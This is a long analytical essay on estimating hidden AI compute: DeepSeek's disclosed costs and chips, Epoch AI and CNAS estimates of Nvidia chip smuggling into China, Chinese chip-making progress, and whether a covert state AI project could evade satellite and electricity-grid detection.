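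If that is right, publishing the number in January would have revealed nothing sensitive, since 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described for V3. The inference from silence was probably wrong. One number missing from one paper has many innocent explanations, unlike the gap Flerov noticed in the physics journals.

The new figure still comes from the company itself. Journal reviewers can judge whether it is plausible, but they can't inspect the computers. It also covers only the last and cheapest step of training.

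| Amount | What it covers | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | Training R1 and its forerunner, starting from V3 | DeepSeek |
| $5.6 million | Training V3, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour | DeepSeek |
| $944 million | Operating all of DeepSeek's servers | Patel and colleagues |
| $1.6 billion | Buying those servers | Patel and colleagues |

All four figures could be true at once. Much of the argument over whether DeepSeek had lied about its costs came from comparing the second figure with the fourth. The Decoder noted that estimates of V3's cost still ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars in September. The range was probably this wide in part because people disagreed about how much research and hardware to include.

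DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work on a smaller prototype. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s before the United States banned their export, though it had an interest in saying so. Neither statement rules out a separate stock of H100s.

Some of Nvidia's records came out in January 2026, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026)). This fits DeepSeek's account of its hardware but may not be independent support for it. The phrase Moolenaar quoted from Nvidia, "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", appears almost word for word in DeepSeek's V3 report, so Nvidia may have been repeating what its customer had published, at least in that passage.

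### Was the January shock about secrecy?

Nvidia's shares fell steeply on 27 January 2025. CTV News reported that investors around the world sold technology stocks because they feared that DeepSeek's cheap models threatened the leading AI companies. The V3 report, which gave the chip-hours and the $5.576 million figure, had been public for a month by then.

Specialists had noticed the company well before that. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, and ChinaTalk had published a translated interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, in November 2024. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek had gradually developed most of the ingredients of R1's success during 2024. An investor who read such newsletters could have known most of this by the start of 2025.

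But the month's delay makes investors look less attentive than they were, because R1 came out only on 20 January. V3 had shown that DeepSeek could train a good conventional model cheaply. R1 showed that it could turn such a model into one roughly as good as OpenAI's o1, which was a few months old, and that might have surprised even a careful reader of the V3 report. Markets had four full trading days to react to R1 before the big fall on the 27th. Some of those who sold that day may have understood the models all along and sold because they expected everyone else to.

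DeepSeek did not disclose several things, mainly its total stock of chips, its research spending and the cost of R1. If it had a hoard of 50,000 Nvidia chips, hiding it probably made the fall in Nvidia's share price worse, because news of the hoard would have reassured shareholders that even a company known for thrift needed many chips. News of R1's low cost, by contrast, would have worried them. The fact that would have calmed people most was that the $5.576 million excluded research, and DeepSeek disclosed that on the same page of its report as the figure.

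So inattention and the real novelty of R1 explain most of the shock, and concealment explains fairly little. Nobody can say what percentage each contributed, because we can't rerun January 2025 with a fully open DeepSeek. Some investors probably also sold because they misjudged the economics of AI rather than DeepSeek itself. Patel and colleagues argued at the time that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, and Nvidia's market value later climbed to $4.5 trillion.

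How strongly markets react to a model is a poor guide to how much its developer has hidden. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it disclosed much less about the model's training than it had before, yet Fortune (2026) predicted a smaller effect on markets, and the largest early moves were in the shares of other Chinese companies.

### Which chips trained V4?

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the new models, gives enough information for the first method. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The second method won't work because the description of the training setup doesn't give the chip type, chip-hours or cost.

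The dispute over the chips began before the release. In December 2025 the technology outlet The Information reported that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched" (China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026)). In February a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation, which the United States bars it from shipping to China. The official thought the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them, but wouldn't say how the government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)).

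When V4 came out, Fortune reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips for training. ChinaTalk concluded that V4 had still been trained on Nvidia chips, but described DeepSeek as stuck with old Hoppers. The Huawei claim may come from confusing training a model with running it. DeepSeek had tested one of its techniques for speeding up the model on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and said it expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei delivered more chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) later described further training of the V4 models on Ascend chips, but that training started from the finished models, so it is hardly evidence of how DeepSeek made them.

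The best evidence came in November from the models themselves. Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random-looking numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The exact numbers depend partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes these numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue recovered these traces from published weights and searched for the combination of seed and hardware that would reproduce them. V3 matched a Hopper chip, as DeepSeek had disclosed. V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash matched two different types of Blackwell chip.

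The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so the best accidental match should have been about 8 standard deviations above the noise, but the top result for each of six Chinese models was at least 49 above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose makers had disclosed their hardware, though a method that was right only 90% of the time would still do that about 8% of the time. For V4-Flash, DePue confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell and ruled out the one alternative he had found, a specially configured AMD chip.

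The fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. DeepSeek could have generated them on a Blackwell and then trained V4 on something else, but it's hard to see why. The fingerprint also can't distinguish smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia from rented ones in Malaysia. As the fund manager Stephen Wu told AFP, American export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".

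The official with access to secrets was apparently right about the type of chip two months before the release. ChinaTalk, working from public sources, got the manufacturer right but the generation wrong. The official's prediction about the traces was less accurate, because DeepSeek left this one in, either not knowing about it or not bothering to remove it. Now that the method is public, a developer could defeat it by generating the starting numbers on another machine. The method also works only on models whose weights are public, which excludes the best American models and any secret project.

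Unemployment Labs also used the two formulas in reverse to estimate cluster sizes from compute. Assuming 35% utilisation and a run of two to three months, it estimated that V4-Pro was trained on 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a full range of 750 to 6,000. It reported that the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. This match supports the method less than it appears to, because V3's published hours imply a utilisation of almost exactly 35%. An analyst who assumes 35% will therefore get the chip-hours right and only has to guess how long the run lasted.

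### When the developer discloses nothing

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models. Where a developer doesn't state a model's training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count operations with the first formula, because the second usually requires a guess about utilisation. If neither is possible, it can estimate compute from test scores. For each of many tests, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It combines this estimate with what it knows about the developer's hardware.

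Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three levels of confidence. Each margin is meant to contain the truth 90% of the time.

| Label | Margin | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times too high or too low | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times | Some details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times | Training time and hardware are mostly guesses |

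GPT-4 falls in the last group because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what. The top of a speculative range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, so a forecaster couldn't use such an estimate to tell a run of V3's size from one ten times larger. The labels also depend on how much a developer has reported, whether or not anyone could verify it, so a complete but false disclosure could earn the best label.

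Estimates based on test scores overstate a model's training compute when its developer uses unusually efficient methods. An analyst who judged V3 by the standard of Llama 3 70B would have overestimated its compute by more than a factor of two. A company that conceals better methods will therefore look as if it is concealing extra chips. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by comparing models with others of similar efficiency, but that requires knowing roughly how efficient the hidden methods are. Outsiders also can't use test scores to estimate the compute behind an unreleased model, because only the company can test it.

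R1 is one case where an estimate can be checked against a later disclosure. In early 2025 Epoch AI used details from DeepSeek's papers to estimate that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. It had to guess how many questions the model practised on at each step, warned that this guess alone could double the result, and thought the estimate equally likely to be too high or too low. In September DeepSeek gave a figure of $294,000, so the estimate was about 3.4 times the disclosed cost. That is just outside the margin for a confident estimate and well inside the margin for a likely one. The wider margin is probably the fairer standard, given how much Epoch AI had to guess.

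An error of that size is respectable for an outsider, and it went in the opposite direction from the one DeepSeek's accusers would have expected. But one case can't show whether the 90% margins are well calibrated, and the cases that become public may not be typical. DeepSeek chose to publish a number that made it look impressively frugal, while a company that had spent ten times what analysts thought would have had less reason to correct them.

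## Counting smuggled chips and secret chip-making

Analysts have to estimate how many chips are smuggled from the cases that come to light. Traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's V4 models suggest that a Chinese company used banned chips, but they don't show how many are in China. The best-known estimates look far apart. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, while Epoch AI put the total by the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100-equivalents.

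### How CNAS reached 140,000

CNAS relied partly on evidence of motive, noting that only two of 22 notable AI models from Chinese developers were trained on Chinese chips. This shows strong demand for American chips but is weak evidence of smuggling, since Chinese companies could legally buy slightly weakened versions until October 2023.

Reporters found more direct evidence. In one case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker. The broker helped it set up a shell company and rented data-centre space so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there. The chips went to China some weeks later. Other smugglers relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

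CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for single cards. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched those averages, the total would be roughly 98,000 chips. But few sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

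CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, small traders buy chips through shell companies, and CNAS multiplied the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* had counted about 70 sellers, and CNAS used a range of 38 to 150. It assumed that each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The geometric means of these ranges are 75 traders and about 1,560 chips per trader, which gives a total of 118,000 chips a year.

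The sales figure matters most. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per trader, which would make the total 14,000. CNAS used a higher figure because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and larger smugglers might have escaped notice. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend more on a judgment about big traders than on the count of visible ones.

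In the other route, real cloud companies in Asia order chips openly and send some on to China. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. These assumptions give a range of 4,000 to 990,000 diverted chips a year.

CNAS combined the routes in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the totals. CNAS gave a 75% chance that only the small traders mattered in 2024, 20% that both routes did, and 5% that the whole framework was wrong. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. CNAS writes that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, but a distribution this wide implies only about a 60% chance of that, so its other phrase, "more likely than not", is more accurate.

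In October 2023 the same researchers had given a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort. Their later median estimate was 11 times as high. They foresaw the growth but apparently underestimated its scale, although the comparison is with their own later estimate, not a known total.

### Estimating the trade from both ends

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways, from chips that left legal supply chains and from chips on sale in China. The two totals should roughly agree, because smugglers must both obtain a chip and pass it on to a user.

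For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed allegations from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed allegations involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for 89% of that computing power. One concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and the other concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

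Epoch AI then discounted the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counted between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also cut the total by about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting. With the middle of each range, about 153,000 H100-equivalents remain.

The correction for undetected smuggling is much larger. Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. It chose this partly by analogy with tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is detected. It argues that detecting a smuggling ring is easier than intercepting a single shipment, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Dividing 153,000 by different detection rates shows how much this guess matters.

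| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The report's text gives the likely range of detection rates as 10% to 80%, but a note gives it as 10% to 60%.

A 25% detection rate means three undetected chips for every detected one. Two cases account for most of the detected chips, so this rate implies roughly six more operations of their size, or a very large number of small ones. Big operations are probably easier to catch, so applying the same rate to operations of every size may overstate the number of undetected chips.

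For the resale estimate, Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method of multiplying the number of traders by the sales of each. It allowed for larger traders between April and July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and, according to the *Financial Times*, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips. It then scaled up the result to include the roughly 18% of smuggled chips that it thought bypassed the brokers journalists can find. The median estimate was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

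Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The resulting median was 660,000, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified if the estimates' errors are independent. These errors are only partly independent, because five cases appear in both sets of evidence and the billion dollars reported by the *Financial Times* may include some of the Super Micro servers.

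Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That confidence depends on the narrowing, because the diversion estimate alone leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the total is 300,000 or lower.

Even 1.6 million would fit Epoch AI's earlier view, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, that smuggling was unlikely to bring in the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with large American companies. But it would mean smugglers had supplied most of China's AI computing power, compared with about a third at the median estimate.

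### Why the totals differ

Epoch AI also compares its numbers with those of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The table gives medians.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
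| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's headline estimate of smuggled chips is almost five times CNAS's, but only 1.2 times as high when both cover the same year and use the same unit. The rest of the gap arises because Epoch AI also includes 2025, which multiplies the chip count by about 2.8, and converts chips to H100-equivalents, which multiplies the result by another 1.4.

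Converting chips to H100 equivalents matters because smugglers have moved to newer chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, as Epoch AI does. In Epoch AI's list of cases, a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total in H100 equivalents can rise quickly even if the number of chips doesn't.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they share inputs. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of traders and their sales. If CNAS was wrong about the big traders, the other estimates probably contain part of the same error.

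### Checks from courts and customs

The Super Micro case is the largest to have reached a court. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The alleged scheme began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

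Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how much was smuggled. The indictment explicitly alleges only that servers worth $510 million reached China, in April and May 2025. At the average price in Epoch AI's list, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 141,000 listed for the whole scheme. Epoch AI counted at least half because other passages in the indictment suggest that most of the servers went to China.

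The Megaspeed figure is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 50,000 missing. They could be in China or somewhere Nvidia didn't look. In *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Greenwood and Cameron report a criminal investigation by the US Justice Department and a separate one in Singapore into suspected false declarations. If all 50,000 chips turned up outside China, the total in the 25% row above would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000, a drop larger than CNAS's median estimate for 2024.

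Seizures are harder to use. Nobody knows what share of shipments customs officers inspect, so seizures can't be scaled up to a total. In June 2026 Malaysian customs found 72 servers worth $12.93 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, which the smugglers had declared as electric components. Together the two are worth about 1% of the alleged Super Micro scheme. Malaysia began requiring permits only in 2025, so a rise in seizures could reflect more searching, just as more satellite pictures made Iraq's depots look busier.

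Public documents show even less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. Its researchers counted only chips named in the records, so they think their totals are almost certainly too low.

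Customs totals provide a better check because they don't depend on catching anyone. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap because selling these chips is legal in China, which gives importers less reason to lie than exporters. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on servers like those in the Super Micro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

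Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since countries often classify goods differently or disagree about where a shipment came from. The gap also probably overlaps with the known cases, so it can't be added to them. But it makes a total of only a few tens of thousands look unlikely. Juniewicz also wrote the April estimate, so the two analyses use independent data but share an analyst.

### Nvidia's objections

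Nvidia has claimed that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* reports that China has a healthy black market in its chips. The guilty pleas now make Nvidia's claim untenable as a general statement. In one smaller case, a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that investigators believe reached China. Nvidia could more reasonably dispute the totals, because nobody has proved a total close to 660,000 in court.

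Nvidia also insists that its customers and partners follow the rules, and argues that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". CNAS answers that Nvidia often sells through server makers and layers of distributors, and that American law gives companies little reason to do more than the minimum checks. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a company can reduce its legal risk by knowing less about its buyers.

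The argument about burden has some merit. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that in November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Smuggling thus made some of Nvidia's legal sales harder. But the threat of such rules gave the company a reason to understate smuggling. Nvidia did put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records.

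Chinese companies can also use banned chips without smuggling them. Tom's Hardware describes engineers who carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives and rented servers there. Epoch AI leaves such computing out of its estimate because it is generally legal. A forecaster estimating how much computing power a Chinese developer can use therefore has to add it.

### The chip in Huawei's phone

Secret manufacturing raises a different problem, because outsiders often don't know whether a factory can make a given chip at all. On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without holding a launch event or explaining its processor. Within about a week TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers denote more advanced processes, and American export controls had aimed to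 hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres.

Specialists had predicted this. In July 2022 TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. This was only moderate evidence that SMIC could make a 7-nanometre phone chip, because a mining chip is much simpler. But in July 2023 Reuters reported that research firms expected Huawei to return to 5G phones that year with chips from SMIC, and Huawei did so within two months.

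Raimondo told Congress in September that the United States had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale". This didn't contradict TechInsights, because taking a phone apart shows how its chip was made, but not how many chips the factory can make or how many it throws away. A forecasting question about whether SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip could have resolved "yes" in 2022, but one about large-scale production would still have been disputed after the phone came out.

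Weeks after the surprise, CNAS (2023) acknowledged China's progress at 7 nanometres but still expected the gap between chips legally available in China and those available elsewhere to grow. By 2025 CNAS judged that the gap had grown. The best banned chip was about seven times as good for AI training as the best legal import, and two to three times as good as the best Chinese chip.

Some chips that looked Chinese were made abroad. CNAS cites reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, made 2 to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips. With two dies in each Ascend 910C and a 75% success rate in assembly, that is enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million chips, several times CNAS's estimate of the number smuggled in during 2024. TSMC said in October 2024 that it had alerted the American government to a possible violation. An analyst who counted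 those chips as Chinese production would have badly overestimated what Chinese factories could do.

### The lithography prototype

SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Making more advanced chips efficiently requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China.

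In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Reuters learned of the machine from people who knew about the project, less than a year after it was finished but about six years into the wider government effort. Outsiders could not buy the machine and take it apart, so they had much weaker evidence about it than about the phone.

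ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology, though the prototype apparently already existed. He could still be right, because a machine that produces EUV light is far from one that can print chips reliably in a factory. According to Reuters, the government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

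Both dates are still ahead, and there is little sign that the prototype has changed production so far. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI still judged in September 2026 that export controls limited Huawei's most important ways of scaling up. It expected Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thought the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei couldn't get foreign memory chips.

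## Whether a secret state AI project could stay hidden

No large covert state AI project has been exposed, so forecasters have to reason from the chips, electricity and people one would need, any of which could give it away. They have to estimate how much computing power a government could hide, and whether it could use that power for long enough to matter before somebody noticed.

For *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project had to estimate whether a state could keep a large AI project secret. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, tell each other where their chips are, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement is of little use if either can run a large project in secret.

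### What China could divert before an agreement

The scenario estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. If it didn't, China could presumably hide more.

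The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the branch that follows a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000, or 0.25% of the total. The scenario's median estimate was higher, at about 1.5 million, before allowing for detection.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a simpler version in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), writing that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the authors' range, so it is a pessimistic figure. He also writes that the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips, but that doesn't follow from the worldwide figure. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. If China's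 share of computing power were the same, 1.4% of the world's total would be about a quarter of China's.

The word "unambiguous" also means that the estimate is of how much China could divert without American agencies being able to prove it. The agencies might still have plenty of suspicious evidence about a diversion of this size, as they did about Iraq's aluminium tubes. A forecaster who only has to give a probability could start to worry much earlier.

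A government might also start with chips it had obtained before the final year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be 0.33% of the scenario's 2029 total, which is more than the hidden project has in the story. But many of those chips are probably running ordinary commercial services, and their owners would notice if they disappeared. Some would also have worn out. One commenter on the scenario thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use, which would hurt any hidden project that couldn't buy replacements.

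### Why the hidden project is so slow

Alexander reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Some readers found this hard to believe. In the scenario, the agreement stops countries about a year before they would otherwise reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years to do that last year of work, especially when it could read everyone else's research.

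According to the paper, progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go into AI research, 200 times as much as the hidden project has. If the pace of research were proportional to computing power, a year of that research would take the hidden project 200 years. If the pace rose only with the square root of computing power, it would take about 14 years. That is close to the reader's interpretation that the hidden project succeeds in about 2044.

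This calculation is much cruder than the paper's model, but it shows which assumption matters. The table gives the years a hidden project would need to do one year of the open world's research if the pace of research is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power of 0.3 | Power of 0.5 | Power of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 6 | 22 | 77 |
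| 500,000 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 2.8 million | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The middle estimate falls from 22 years to 6 between the bottom and the top of the range for hidden chips. For a project with 500,000 chips, uncertainty about how research responds to computing power produces a wider spread, from 5 years to 41, so an inspector who learned exactly how many chips were missing would still not know how urgent the problem was.

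Leaks of better methods could shorten all these times. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project could use each new method too. Plan A therefore aims for most permitted progress to come from larger computers, which a hidden project can't copy. It would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular hardware. It is doubtful that regulators could do this. One critic imagines a 200-person American agency trying to decide whether an Indian company's new training data has made its model slightly too capable, while also handling complaints that a floating data centre harms fish.

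### Too worried or not worried enough

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the plan doesn't block the most dangerous route to superhuman AI, in which researchers may discover and publish a method so efficient that it can run on modest hardware. Then 0.1% of the world's computing power would be plenty, and counting chips would no longer protect anyone. The commenter would restrict what researchers can tell each other, much as governments do with knowledge about nuclear weapons.

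Another commenter answered that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large-scale computing, so a small group is unlikely to find such a method alone. If that is right, limiting computing power also limits the search for ways to do without it. But the figure is a rough judgment, and the remaining 10% might include the discovery that matters. Secrecy would also create a problem if American and Chinese officials shared an extremely efficient method and kept it from everyone else, because each government could run it without the other knowing.

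Other critics think this worry is excessive. One argues that any government frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would be too frightened to cheat. This critic also puts the chance that espionage would expose a covert project at more than 70%, and says discovery could lead to bombing. Even a successful project, on this view, would have to build factories, robots or drones before it could use its AI to dominate anyone, and satellites would detect them.

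The argument about fear is the weaker part. A government that thinks AI is dangerous may still think it more dangerous for a rival to have it alone, and the Soviet Union broke the ban on germ weapons within about two years of signing it. The argument about factories is better, but it depends on how much industry already exists. Plan A already has large robot industries and huge legal data centres, so most of what a secretly developed AI needed might already be built. The same critic would rather dismantle the chip industry altogether. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner little advantage in Plan A but might be decisive in a world that had given up all its other chips.

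### What satellites can find

Five hundred thousand H100s would draw roughly 500 MW, and newer chips with the same computing power would draw perhaps half that. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A project the size of the one in the scenario would draw 25 to 50 times that much power if it were all in one place.

Cooling equipment makes a large data centre stand out. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers to get rid of the heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller data centres don't have such an obvious sign.

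| Size in H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment that is unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Little evidence supports the 10 MW figure, which comes from one open study. An image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the study's sample, and the four it missed were between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. This shows that satellites can find sites of 10 MW, but it doesn't rule out their finding smaller ones, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better than a public classifier.

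The owners of the study's data centres weren't trying to hide them, either. If a state tried to hide a site, even one with 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice, but a project of 500,000 would need five such sites.

Finding a building is also easier than finding out what it is for. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, with 70% confidence, and it probably misses many Chinese ones. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines use similar amounts of electricity around the clock. Under an agreement like Plan A, any undeclared data centre would be suspicious. Without such an agreement, a government can say that the building belongs to an internet company, and that may be true of most of the computers inside.

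Tracing chips helps analysts count them but is much less useful for locating them. Most of the world's AI chips have a known owner, but the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified house only about 15% of them. The rough upper limit of a million chips for the largest hidden cluster would be too low if a known owner secretly moved its chips, and it will rise with production unless somebody tracks the new ones. A million is about 5% of today's total. Plan A's figure is much lower, at 1.4%, because it assumes that both countries open their sales records and admit inspectors.

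### Electricity meters

Investigators with access to the electricity grid could look for much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, considers a private group that secretly trains a model in the United States on many small clusters. The smallest cluster has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. It runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time. In one set of measurements, only six of the 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW had a load nearly as steady as the cluster's.

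Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year. At the peak there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW by Parshall's estimate. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

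A cluster on the premises of a much larger electricity user is harder to pick out, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible sites. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could conceal a 16-chip cluster. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP finished within two years would need about 131 such clusters, so a random visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. After 5,400 visits, the chance of having missed every cluster is (1 − 1/1,800)^5,400, or about 5%. Over two years, that is about 2,700 inspections a year. Parshall's more exact figure is 2,649.

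| Size of training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one | Inspections a year in Parshall's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
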